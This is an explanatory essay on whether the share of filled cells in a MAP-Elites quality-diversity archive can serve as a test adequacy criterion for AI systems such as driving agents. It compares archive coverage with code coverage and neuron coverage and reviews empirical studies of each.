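# Does Filling a Quality-Diversity Archive Show That Testing Was Adequate?

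## What an archive cell is and what an adequacy criterion has to do

Quality-diversity search is a family of methods that collect many good solutions of different kinds, whereas ordinary optimisation looks for a single best one. It developed in evolutionary robotics, and software testers have since applied it to AI systems. In testing, a solution is a test case, and a good one makes the system under test fail badly. The search sorts test cases into the cells of a grid, called the archive, and keeps in each cell the test with the most severe failure found there. This gives the tester a map of where the system fails and the percentage of cells that hold a test.

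Programmers have reported percentages of this sort for decades, such as statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that its tests execute. A team may decide that it has tested enough once the figure reaches a certain level, and a rule of that kind is called a test adequacy criterion. People who test driving systems want one. Four practitioners at one company, who proposed questions for the literature review *From Research to Practice* (2026), asked which coverage metrics define "enough testing" for a car that shares the road with others. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reported no established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. Archive coverage is an obvious candidate, provided it can support a decision that testing is sufficient.

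### How the search fills its grid

The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) applied to neural networks and soft robots in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a performance measure and a few features of interest. In testing, the performance measure becomes the *severity*, a score for how badly the system did on a test. The features make up the *descriptor*, the measured properties of a test, or of the system's behaviour during it, that determine where the test belongs in the archive. Dividing each feature's range into levels produces a grid, and a *cell* is one combination of levels, such as "dense traffic, sharp bends". Mouret and Clune let the user choose how fine the levels are based on preference or available computing power, so the number of cells need not reflect anything about the system under test.

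The search starts with a batch of random tests, runs each one and files it in its cell. Then it repeats these steps until it reaches a stopping condition, usually the end of its budget:

1. Pick a filled cell at random and take the test stored there.
2. Make a slightly altered copy of that test.
3. Run the system on the copy, and measure the copy's descriptor and severity.
4. Find the cell that matches the descriptor. If it is empty, or if the new test is more severe than the stored one, store the new test there and drop the old one. Otherwise discard the new test.

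The test stored in a cell is called its *elite*. Tests compete only within their own cell, so a mild failure on a straight road keeps its place even if tests on sharp bends fail far more severely. An elite is the most severe test found so far in its cell, and a more severe one may exist. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) therefore treats an elite's score as a lower bound on the cell's true severity. The paper used MAP-Elites to attack models that grade individual reasoning steps, with a grid that crossed five kinds of edit to the reasoning with five sizes of edit.

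A tester controls the ingredients of a test but may learn its descriptor, and therefore its cell, only by running it. If the tester could put a test into any cell, most of this machinery would be unnecessary, because one could go through the cells in turn, as Mouret and Clune remark.

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to testing deep learning systems. One of its two subjects was a neural network that steers a simulated car. The tool represents a road as a smooth curve through a few control points and alters a test by moving those points slightly. It then checks that the new road is valid, meaning that its start and end differ, it fits inside a fixed square, and it does not cross itself. The score is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane centre during the run. It turns negative when the car leaves the lane, so the search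 maximises severity by minimising the score. To place a test in the archive, the tool multiplies each feature by a constant and rounds down. For a feature that runs from 0 to 1 and a constant of 5, a value of 0.47 becomes 2.35, which rounds down to 2, the third of five levels numbered from 0.

### One archive, three numbers

Consider an invented example. A tester runs MAP-Elites against a simulated driving agent that has to keep to its lane. The descriptor has two parts, both measured during the run: how much traffic the agent meets and how sharply the road curves. Five levels of each make 25 cells. Severity is the agent's greatest distance from the lane centre divided by half the lane's width, so 1 is the edge of the lane and anything above 1 is a failure. When the budget runs out, the elites have these severities, with a dash for an empty cell:

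| Road | No traffic | Light | Moderate | Heavy | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Gentle bends | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | – |
| Moderate bends | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | – |
| Sharp bends | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | – |
| Very sharp bends | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 | – | – |

Twenty cells hold a test, and in six of them the test is a failure. Write $M$ for the number of cells, $V$ for the set of cells in which the search ran at least one valid test, $F$ for the set in which it found at least one failure, and $s(c)$ for the severity of the elite in cell $c$. Then

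$$\text{visited-cell coverage} = \frac{|V|}{M} = \frac{20}{25} = 0.80$$

$$\text{failing-cell coverage} = \frac{|F|}{M} = \frac{6}{25} = 0.24$$

$$\text{QD-score} = \sum_{c \in V} s(c) = 15.6$$

Shihab and Afrin insist on keeping the two fractions separate, and the example shows why. A better agent that never left its lane would reduce failing-cell coverage to zero under the same testing, but visited-cell coverage would still be 0.80 if the search reached the same cells. The term "archive coverage" on its own means visited-cell coverage. For example, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) define it in *DEI* as the fraction of grid cells occupied. The word "valid" in the definition of $V$ also matters. *WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for judging tests of driving systems in simulated worlds, warns that high coverage without a validity check may reward implausible events or simulator artefacts.

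The QD-score mixes breadth and severity, so it is hard to interpret as evidence about testing. The same 15.6 could come from twenty cells at 0.78 each, with no failures, or from thirteen cells at 1.2 each, every one a failure. Breadth and total score can also rank two searches differently. Donaghy and Rastogi had language models write small programs that fight each other inside a simulated computer, and compared archives built with the same total number of model calls. A single search filled 63.0% of the cells and scored 20.46. Four linked searches using the same model filled fewer cells, 59.0%, but scored 29.85. Four using different models did best on both measures, filling 80.6% and scoring 45.90.

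Researchers also disagree about the denominator. Mouret and Clune note that a cell may stay empty because no possible solution belongs there or because the search missed one that exists. They want to divide by only the cells that could be filled. Since nobody knows how many those are, they substitute the number of cells filled by at least one run of any algorithm in the experiment. Shihab and Afrin, like Donaghy and Rastogi, divide by the whole grid. If three of the five empty cells in the driving example were physically impossible, Mouret and Clune's ideal version would give 20/22, or 0.91.

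### What makes a set of tests adequate

Edsger Dijkstra observed in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, looked for conditions under which it could show their absence. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey of the next two decades, credit them with seeing that the central question of testing is what a test criterion is. For Goodenough and Gerhart, a criterion specifies which properties of a program the tests must exercise to be thorough, and a program that passes a thorough test contains no errors.

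They required a criterion to be reliable and valid. It is *reliable* if all the test sets that satisfy it lead to the same verdict on the program. It is *valid* if, for every error in the program, some test set that satisfies the criterion can reveal it. If a criterion met both requirements, passing a single satisfying test set would prove the program correct, because a program with an error would fail at least one such set, by validity, and therefore all of them, by reliability.

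"Fill 80% of the cells" is plainly not reliable in this sense. A second run could fill twenty cells with tests that the agent happens to pass. But this is no special defect of archives. Zhu and colleagues report that Howden had shown by 1976 that no computable criterion meets both demands, and researchers turned to approximations that people could actually apply. Statement coverage is one of them. Mutation testing is another: the tester plants faults in copies of the program, known as mutants, and counts the share of mutants that the tests notice. (A fault is the defect itself; a failure is the wrong behaviour it causes.)

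Today's textbook definition of a coverage criterion, which Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) quote from Ammann and Offutt in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, is a rule or collection of rules that imposes test requirements on a test set. The rules must state those requirements completely and unambiguously, and the coverage level is the share of them that the tests satisfy. The definition includes no guarantee of correctness. Johnson-Matthews (2024) explains coverage with jelly beans in *Introduction to Software Testing*, a set of course slides. The beans come in six flavours and four colours. Someone who has eaten lemon, pistachio, pear and tangerine has covered four of the six flavours (67%) and all four colours (100%). The two percentages differ because the same beans are divided up in different ways.

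Visited-cell coverage fits this definition well. The grid imposes 25 requirements of the form "run at least one valid test with this much traffic and this much curvature", and the archive satisfies 20 of them. Failing-cell coverage fits badly because its requirement would be "make the agent fail in this cell", which no tester can satisfy where the agent does not fail. Zhu and colleagues also note that the usual measurements of adequacy do not depend on whether the program's outputs are correct. Failing-cell coverage may still be the more interesting number, but it measures the agent as much as the tests.

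The textbook definition includes no link to faults, so a criterion can be complete and unambiguous but still useless. Zhu and colleagues, who generally favour adequacy criteria, concede that the exact relationship between a given criterion and the correctness of software that passes the test "remains unclear". For any particular criterion, the link has to be established separately, either by an argument about the requirements or by experiments.

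### Stopping, comparing and generating

Testers use adequacy criteria for three purposes, and a number can be good for one of them without being good for the others.

The oldest use of an adequacy criterion is as a stopping rule. Zhu and colleagues write it as a function $C(p, s, t)$ that takes a program $p$, its specification $s$ and a test set $t$, and returns true if testing may stop and false otherwise. Often the function instead returns a degree of adequacy between 0 and 1, which a tester can turn into a stopping rule by choosing a threshold $r$ and stopping once $C(p, s, t) \geq r$. With $r = 0.8$, testing of the driving agent is over. This use demands the most of a criterion, because 0.80 has to be *sufficient*, not just better than 0.70. Zhu and colleagues admit that in practice testing commonly stops when the money or the time runs out.

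Researchers also often use criteria to compare test suites, and thus the methods that produced them, as Sharma (2013) observes in *Guidelines for Coverage-Based Comparisons of Non-Adequate Test Suites*. Only the order of the suites matters for this use. If suites with higher coverage tend to find more faults, the comparison is informative even when nobody can say what level of coverage is sufficient. Mouret and Clune proposed coverage for this purpose, as one of four measures for search algorithms, and Donaghy and Rastogi's percentages are also comparative measures.

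The remaining use of an adequacy criterion is as a target for generating tests. *Structural Testing*, a textbook chapter, suggests that testers in practice care less about whether they are done than about which tests to add to meet the remaining requirements. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, give a recent example from systems that look up passages in a document collection before a language model answers. Their criterion is the share of passages that at least one test query retrieves. If a suite's queries retrieve only 3 of 100 passages, its coverage is 3%, however good the answers are. Their procedure writes new queries aimed at passages that no query has retrieved, and stops at a coverage level the tester chose in advance, so that level is both the target and the stopping rule. They add that full coverage is not always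 desirable, since some passages may be boilerplate or irrelevant to the task.

Coverage in MAP-Elites can be put to a similar double use. The algorithm stores any valid test that lands in an empty cell, which steadily raises coverage, and Mouret and Clune list "a certain percentage of the map cells being filled" among the conditions on which a run might end. They meant this as a condition for ending a search, and using it to decide when to end testing needs its own justification.

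### The formal properties

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues consider three properties essential to an adequacy measure $f$. First, adding tests must never lower its value, so if suite $X$ is part of suite $Y$, then $f(X) \leq f(Y)$. Second, the order in which the tests run must not affect the value. Third, the measure must have a known maximum, since otherwise nobody can tell how far testing still has to go.

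Even a well-regarded measure can break all three requirements. Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, tracks how widely the outputs of a network's neurons vary across a test suite. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues take a single neuron and two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although no test has been removed. Yuan and colleagues had proposed a patch that counts a test only when it raises the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The final value is 62.5 if the ±5 tests run first and 100 if the ±10 tests do. In experiments, the order of evaluation lowered the measured value by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no upper limit, so it cannot be expressed as a percentage of work done. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues allow that it could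 still help to guide test generation, even though it does not work as an adequacy criterion.

Zhu and colleagues set out a stricter list of requirements from measurement theory. Besides never falling as tests are added, an adequacy measure should give 0 to the empty test set and 1 to the exhaustive one. It should also show diminishing returns, so that the more testing has already happened, the less a given batch of tests can add. Counting discrete items, such as statements or cells, tends to meet these requirements automatically, though an archive can fail to meet them if the edges of the grid move during the search.

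Lacking the formal properties can disqualify a measure, but having them does not show that a high value has anything to do with faults. For example, one could count the distinct tests run, up to 1,000, and divide by 1,000. For any system with at least 1,000 possible inputs, this measure starts at 0, never falls, ignores order, reaches a known maximum of 1 and shows no increasing returns, but it only records effort.

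### What "80% of cells filled" would have to mean

Filling 80% of cells would show that testing was adequate only if several conditions held. The elite in each visited cell would have to represent all the untested scenarios in that cell. In the driving example, a severity of 0.9 on moderate bends in moderate traffic would have to be good evidence that no scenario of that kind pushes the agent out of its lane. The five empty cells would have to be impossible or unimportant, but in this archive they are next to cells with failures. The agent's failures would have to depend on traffic and curvature; if low sun blinds the agent, a full grid could miss the problem. Fuller archives would have to be associated with finding more of the existing faults. These conditions would have to hold even though the search that produced the percentage was designed to raise it.

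The favourable answer, which draws on work such as that of Zohdinasab and colleagues, is that cells built from interpretable features represent kinds of behaviour, so a fuller archive records more kinds of behaviour tried. Shihab and Afrin give a conditional answer. They prove that coverage can limit the average severity and the share of bad cells, provided that each counted cell comes with a valid upper bound on its severity, but that the fraction of cells filled alone cannot limit the worst case. Sceptics answer that such conditions are unlikely to hold, and that archive coverage will turn out like neuron coverage (the share of a network's neurons that some test activates above a chosen threshold), which search can raise without testing well.

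## The sceptical view, drawn from neuron coverage

In 2017 researchers began to measure how much of a neural network a set of tests exercises, much as programmers measure how much of a program's code their tests run. Most of the studies that later checked these measures found little connection between a high score and good testing. Sceptics think archive coverage repeats the mistake of dividing a system's possible behaviour into parts, counting the parts that tests have reached, and taking a high count as a sign of thorough testing. Researchers had already argued over that inference for ordinary programs.

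### The dispute over code coverage

A test cannot reveal a fault in code that it never runs, so low coverage is a clear warning. High coverage is less clearly reassuring, because larger test suites tend to run more code and also to find more faults. Coverage and fault detection could therefore rise together even if higher coverage did not itself help to find faults.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to separate the two effects. They used five Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines, each with between 628 and 7,947 developer-written tests. From each program's tests they drew 1,000 random suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, for 31,000 suites in all. They measured each suite's statement coverage and two stricter kinds of coverage. They measured its effectiveness using mutants, which are copies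 of the program with a small change, such as an altered constant or a removed method call.

They scored effectiveness in two ways. The raw score is the share of all mutants that a suite detects. The normalised score counts only mutants in lines that the suite runs, so it measures how thoroughly the suite checks the code it reaches. In their example, one suite covers 50% of the code and detects 80% of the mutants there, while another covers 60% and detects 70%. If mutants are equally common throughout the code, the raw scores are 40% and 42%, so the second suite detects slightly more mutants in total although it checks the code it reaches less thoroughly.

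Inozemtseva and Holmes compared coverage with effectiveness using Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1, when two rankings are opposite, to 1, when they are identical. τ between coverage and the raw score was between 0.79 and 0.95 for all five programs when suite size was ignored. It was always lower among suites of the same size. For Joda Time, a date and time library, it fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. For Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the suite size and the kind of coverage. Correlations with the normalised score were generally low once size was fixed. The stricter kinds of coverage did no better than statement coverage. They concluded that coverage helps developers find under-tested code but is a poor target for quality.

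Six years later Holmes co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues against this method of holding suite size fixed by drawing tests at random. Developers instead write tests to exercise a feature or reproduce a bug, and most automatic generators build new tests from earlier ones. Coverage and suite size also rise together, so fixing the size removes much of the variation in coverage, which is bound to weaken the correlation.

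There is a further problem when researchers ask whether suites detect one particular fault. In one of the paper's examples, 23 of the 6,068 available tests detect a certain fault. A random suite containing a tenth of the tests includes at least one of those 23 with probability of about $1 - 0.9^{23} = 0.91$. Since nearly every suite succeeds, there is hardly any difference between suites left to explain. If $p$ is the probability of success and $z_{1-p}$ the matching point on the normal curve, the largest correlation that a normally distributed measure can reach is

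$$r_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi p(1-p)}}\, e^{-z_{1-p}^2/2}$$

That gives 0.56 in this example, so a perfect measure would look mediocre. This objection does not apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who counted thousands of mutants instead of asking about single faults, but the complaints about random suites and reduced variation do.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues then ran their own experiment on 231 real faults in Java programs. They picked developers' tests in random order, kept each one that covered something new, and stopped when coverage could rise no further. At each step, they compared the tests they had kept with a random set of the same size. On average, the sets chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the fault. But when the researchers reduced a fault-detecting set to a smaller one with the same coverage, the smaller set was substantially less able to detect the fault.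 So coverage can be a sensible guide to which test to add next, even though reaching 100% is no sign that the tests are sufficient.

The suite-size problem is extreme for archives. On a fixed grid, an archive holds one test per filled cell, so its coverage is its size divided by the number of cells. If researchers compared only archives of equal size, coverage would not vary, and they could not correlate it with anything. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues recommend giving automatic test generators the same budget, which for archives means the same number of test runs.

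### How neuron coverage works

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, small units that each combine numbers from earlier neurons and pass on a result. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage because code coverage is almost useless for such systems. A network's behaviour depends on numbers learned from data, and the same code runs for nearly any input. In every network tested, ten randomly chosen inputs ran all of the code but activated at most 34% of the neurons.

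A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one test. For a set of neurons $N$ and a set of tests $T$,

$$\text{NC}(T, t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Suppose a network has six neurons and two tests produce these outputs:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
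| Test 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

With a threshold of 0, the first test activates A, B, D and F, so coverage is 4/6, or 67%. The second test adds C, which raises coverage to 83%. With a threshold of 0.75, the first test activates only A, so coverage is 1/6, or 17%, and the second test adds nothing.

Real networks show the same sensitivity. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the coverage that ordinary images achieved on eight networks. It averaged 85.6% with a threshold of 0 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75. Early work on neuron coverage offered no settled way to choose the threshold. Testers are similarly free to choose how finely to divide an archive's grid, and that choice can change the percentage without any change to the tests.

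Pei and colleagues used neuron coverage as a target from the start. Their tool, DeepXplore, needs at least two networks trained for the same task, and starts from an image that all of them classify alike. It then adjusts the image step by step, both to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. A disagreement means that at least one network is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the image. The tool stops when it reaches the coverage the user asked for.

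DeepXplore found thousands of erroneous behaviours in fifteen networks. For three networks that steer a car, it started from 12 images and reached 100% neuron coverage in 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. The coverage figure excludes the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. A sceptic would take this speed as a warning, because few people would accept meeting a criterion in 12 seconds as enough testing for a car.

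Pei and colleagues had evidence that the neurons an image activates are related to what it shows. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, two images of the same digit shared about 74 of their roughly 84 active neurons, while images of different digits shared about 46. They also ran their tool three times with the coverage objective and three times without it, starting from 2,000 images of digits. With the objective, coverage rose by little more than one percentage point, and the number of disagreements found fell from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658.

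They did not regard this as a failure, because a tool can inflate the number of disagreements by making tiny changes to an image that already causes one. They preferred to measure diversity, which the coverage objective increased in all three runs. However, they measured it as the average distance between the altered images and the original. A set of images can score well on that measure even if they all differ from the original in the same direction, so the result does not show that the errors had different causes.

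In 2018 Ma and colleagues proposed several finer measures under the name DeepGauge. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, describe four of them:

- *k-multisection neuron coverage* takes the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data, divides it into $k$ equal sections, and counts the share of all sections that the tests reach.
- *Neuron boundary coverage* counts how often tests push neurons outside that range, with one region below it and one above it for each neuron.
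- *Strong neuron activation coverage* counts only the regions above the range.
- *Top-k neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that were among the $k$ most active in their layer on at least one test.

Multisection coverage closely resembles an archive, since it also divides measured ranges into levels and counts the levels that tests reach. The division can be very fine, as Chen, Yan and colleagues used $k$ = 1,000 sections per neuron, which gives 268,000 sections for a network of 268 neurons.

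### The case against it

Within two years, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) questioned whether coverage explained the many errors that *DeepXplore* and its successors had reported. These tools also searched directly for inputs that fool the network, and such inputs were spread throughout the space that the coverage criteria divide up. The search could therefore have found many errors without any help from coverage. The same explanation could apply to MAP-Elites, which maximises severity within every cell. An archive full of failures may show that the search for severity worked, while providing little evidence that filling cells was useful.

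In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger study. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each one in three ways to produce images that fool it, and retrained it on those images, for 100 networks in all. They then compared eight coverage measures with two measures of robustness. One, the CLEVER score, estimates how much an image must change before the network classifies it differently. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score, between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust.

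This result bears only indirectly on test adequacy, though people often cite it against neuron coverage. For that comparison, Dong and colleagues kept each dataset's test images the same and varied the networks. The correlation therefore shows whether networks in which the same images activate more neurons are harder to fool, not whether one set of tests finds more faults than another. Even a good adequacy criterion could fail to correlate with robustness here, since thorough tests can be run on a bad network. The paper's retraining results are more relevant, as they show that networks whose coverage had risen more did not become more robust.

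Harel-Canada and colleagues varied the tests themselves. They used eight networks: four that read handwritten digits, two that classify photographs of objects and two that steer a car. They also used two standard attack algorithms, which look for a small change to an image that makes a network give the wrong answer. Earlier researchers had found that such attacks hardly alter neuron coverage, so Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term to raise it. Leaving out a scaling constant, their version of one attack looks for a change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that solves

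$$\min_{\delta}\; \text{loss}(x+\delta) + \|\delta\| + w \sum_{l} D\big(\text{out}_l(x+\delta),\, U\big)$$

The loss is low when the network is wrong, and $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the change. The new term measures how far the outputs in each layer $l$ are from uniform ($U$). Reducing it evens out the activity in a layer, so inactive neurons begin to respond. The weight $w$ ranged from 0 to 100,000.

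This produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. The researchers used four activation thresholds. For every combination of network, attack and threshold, they calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network, which gave 64 results. They did the same for two other qualities they wanted in a test suite: natural-looking images and an even spread of answers from the network. They had expected strong positive correlations, above 0.7.

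| Quality of the test suite | Strongly positive results, out of 64 | Negative results, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 2 | 33 |
| Natural images | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 | 21 |

The results for defects were poor and erratic. With a threshold of 0.2, one digit-reading network had a correlation of 0.76 under one attack and −0.16 under the other. Both strongly positive results came from this network under the first attack, at neighbouring thresholds.

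The attack and the coverage term both change the same image, so a heavier weight on coverage leaves less room for the attack. The share of images that fooled the network fell steadily, from 65% with no weight on coverage to 35% with the heaviest. This negative result shows that pursuing coverage weakened the attack, but not that high-coverage tests are worse at finding faults when there is no such trade-off. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against using it as the objective for generating tests.

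Their other two findings are harder to dismiss because they show how the search raised coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured naturalness with two scores used to judge generated images. One, the Fréchet Inception Distance, is low when a set of images closely resembles the originals. A suite with 29% coverage had a distance of 0.10, and a suite with 33% coverage had a distance of 2.96, so a small rise in coverage went with much more distorted images.

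To examine the spread of answers, they took 30 images of each digit from 0 to 9, all of which the network classified correctly, and altered them to raise coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, to 0.34, but the share of the network's answers that were "8" rose from 10% to 45%. The researchers had already found that images of eights tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits. Making many different digits look like eights to the network was therefore an easier way to activate more neurons than exploring varied behaviour.

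Harel-Canada and colleagues also question whether a neuron is a sensible thing to count. Visualisations show single neurons that respond to cats, foxes and cars alike, whereas Pei and colleagues had assumed that each neuron tends to pick out its own feature of an image. Even if neurons were perfectly specialised, with one detecting vehicles and another detecting stop signs, a single image containing both would activate both neurons. Coverage would then be complete without any test of a vehicle alone, a stop sign alone or an empty road.

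### Some more favourable evidence

Chen, Yan and colleagues first showed why earlier support for these measures was weak. Researchers had typically added attack images to a test set, seen coverage rise, and concluded that coverage tracks the ability to reveal errors. Chen, Yan and colleagues started with 5,000 ordinary images, which had a multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 attack images raised coverage to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%, so the increase with attack images could have come from having more tests.

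They then fixed the number of tests at 100, 500 or 1,000 and varied the mix of ordinary and attack inputs across nine network-dataset pairs covering both images and speech. Neuron coverage and its DeepGauge variants generally correlated only weakly, if at all, with the share of tests that revealed errors. Strong neuron activation coverage had the strongest correlation.

*Surprise coverage*, a different kind of measure, did better. It scores how unusual a network's internal response to each test is, compared with its responses to the training data. It then divides the range of possible scores into sections and calculates the share that the tests reach. One version had a moderate to extremely strong correlation with test effectiveness for more than half of the nine pairs, but it was unstable and its settings were hard to choose.

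This result matters for archives because surprise coverage is in effect an archive with a single feature. It measures a property of each test, divides that property into levels and counts the levels that hold a test. The studies of neuron coverage therefore suggest that the usefulness of such a count depends greatly on the property measured, and they do not show that all such counts fail. Surprise may also be a favourable case, since a network is more likely to be wrong about inputs that differ from its training data. Whether the same holds for a feature such as road curvature would need to be checked.

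Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, compared retraining a network on images that raise neuron coverage with retraining it on images that don't. They altered training images, for example by rotating them, blurring them or changing their brightness, and kept those the network got wrong. If coverage identifies better tests, retraining on the images that raised it should produce better networks. On eleven measures of quality, they found no statistically significant difference between networks retrained on the two kinds of image. They also found that attacks that ignore coverage caused significantly more errors than a tool guided by it.

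They also reported a result more favourable to coverage. Retraining on images from the attacks did not repair the errors that the coverage-guided tool had found, and retraining on that tool's images did not repair the errors that the attacks had found. The two methods apparently found different weaknesses. The coverage-guided tool could rotate and blur images, which the attacks could not, but limiting it to the kinds of change that the attacks use did not change this result. A method that finds fewer errors can therefore still be worth running, which is roughly what advocates of quality-diversity search argue. However, the experiment does not show that coverage caused the difference in errors, because the tool also searched in a different way.

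In 2023 Yuan and colleagues tried to repair the approach with Neural Coverage, the measure whose value can fall when a tester adds tests. It uses the distribution of outputs across a layer instead of individual neurons. They also set out eight requirements for a good criterion and reported strong experimental results. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues question both the formula and the results. Checking a criterion requires independent evidence of which test suites are better, and they doubt the ranking that Yuan and colleagues treated as correct. Validating archive coverage involves the same difficulty. If researchers assume that more varied suites are better, a measure of variety will pass their check even if it is unrelated to faults.

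### Measuring a suite and aiming at a number

Coverage can describe a test suite built for other reasons, or it can be the goal the suite is built to meet. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues draw this distinction for ordinary programs, and it helps explain results that otherwise seem to conflict. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the coverage of randomly drawn suites, and Chen, Yan and colleagues measured the coverage of mixtures of images. Harel-Canada and colleagues used coverage as a goal, as did Pei and colleagues.

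Aiming at coverage can help, as it did when Chen, Gopinath and colleagues used coverage to choose among developers' tests. Each of those tests already had a purpose before anyone looked at its coverage, so a test that ran new code usually checked something new. An algorithm that can alter every pixel of an image can produce inputs that no developer would have written, and some of them raise coverage without testing anything useful. For example, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that two earlier coverage-guided tools, one of them DeepXplore, turned many driving scenes into completely white images while keeping the original steering angle as the correct answer.

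MAP-Elites also creates its own tests and keeps any valid one that lands in an empty cell, so the sceptic expects it to fail in the same way. A validity check like the one DeepHyperion applies to its roads would rule out the equivalent of a white image, but not the equivalent of the eights, where the search raised the number in the easiest way. For instance, a road generator might fill most of the "sharp bends" cells by adding the same harmless kink to the end of every road.

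### The argument applied to archives

Some objections to neuron coverage do not apply to archives. One image can activate thousands of neurons, which is how DeepXplore reached full coverage from a dozen images. A test in an archive fills only one cell, so filling 20 cells takes at least 20 different tests. An archive also covers combinations of features. An archive with the two features "vehicle present" and "stop sign present" would have four cells, and an image with both would fill only one. People also choose an archive's features because they understand them, whereas they do not understand most neurons.

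The sceptic therefore needs more than a resemblance. Put as an argument about archives themselves, the case has four premises. They deny conditions that "80% of cells filled" would have to meet to show adequate testing, and researchers can test each of them:

1. Given the same number of test runs, searches that fill more cells do not reliably reveal more faults. To check this, researchers can plant known faults in a system, run several searches with equal budgets, and see whether the fuller archives reveal more of the faults.
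2. A search that gains by filling cells will often fill them with tests that are poor at revealing faults. Researchers can compare its tests with tests from the same cells that somebody produced without trying to raise coverage.
3. The features that define the grid miss much of what makes the system fail. If so, failures that people find by other means, such as accident reports, should be scattered across the grid with little relation to its cells, and a grid built from different features should give a different picture of where the system is weak.
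4. The one test kept in a cell is poor evidence about the other tests that belong there. Researchers can run many more tests in cells that look safe and count the failures.

If all four premises are true, a high percentage of filled cells is not evidence of adequate testing. The neuron coverage experiments make the premises plausible but cannot establish them, because none involved an archive. The premises also cast doubt on different uses of archive coverage. If fuller archives do reveal more faults for the same effort, testers can use archive coverage to compare suites, even if it sometimes misleads them. But if one test reveals little about the rest of its cell, they cannot use archive coverage to decide when to stop testing, even if it ranks suites well.

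## The favourable view, that cells stand for kinds of behaviour

Supporters of archive coverage think cells are better to count than neurons because people can understand what they stand for. A tester who sees an empty cell labelled "dense traffic, very sharp bends" knows which road to build next. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, ask what it means for a neuron to be uncovered and what anyone should do about it. They measure coverage on a grid over the inputs instead. In one example, they placed 45 images of handwritten digits, with no 2s or 6s among them, in a grid of 100 cells, and the images filled 34. Their method can turn an empty cell into an image. Some of the empty cells produced the missing 2s and 6s, and one produced an unusual style of 0 that the tests also lacked.

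A given set of inputs also gets the same coverage on an input grid whichever network is under test. Byun and colleagues compare two networks whose neurons use different functions to compute their outputs. One function gives only positive outputs, so a single image can activate nearly every neuron if the threshold is zero. The other gives outputs between −1 and 1, so the same image gives much lower neuron coverage. This difference doesn't reflect how thoroughly either network was tested, and it matters because developers often change and retrain networks. Grids lose this advantage when the descriptor includes the system's behaviour, such as how much the car steers, because the same road may then land in a different cell after retraining.

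The other main difference is severity. A neuron counts as covered even if the input that activates it is easy, whereas a filled cell in MAP-Elites records an attempt to break the system there. However, the percentage of cells filled doesn't show how thoroughly the search tested each cell. A cell that received one mild test counts the same as one in which the search ran a hundred tests and kept the worst.

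Zohdinasab and colleagues come closest to stating the favourable view outright. They think good test generation should exercise different behaviours of a system. A search can do this by exploring the feature space widely, which they measure by counting filled cells. They want to test as many regions as possible so that they do not miss those with failures. For this to work, the features must be meaningful to people and related to how the system fails.

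### How people chose the features

DeepHyperion was the first tool to apply this kind of search to deep learning systems, and its developers devised a procedure for choosing features. Several assessors look at existing inputs and the system's outputs, name the properties they notice, and rate each input on those properties, usually on a five-level scale. In a pilot round, two assessors rate each input, then meet to settle disagreements of more than one level and add any feature they overlooked. In the main round, one assessor per input is enough. Finally, the researchers try several formulas for each feature and keep the one that correlates best with the human ratings.

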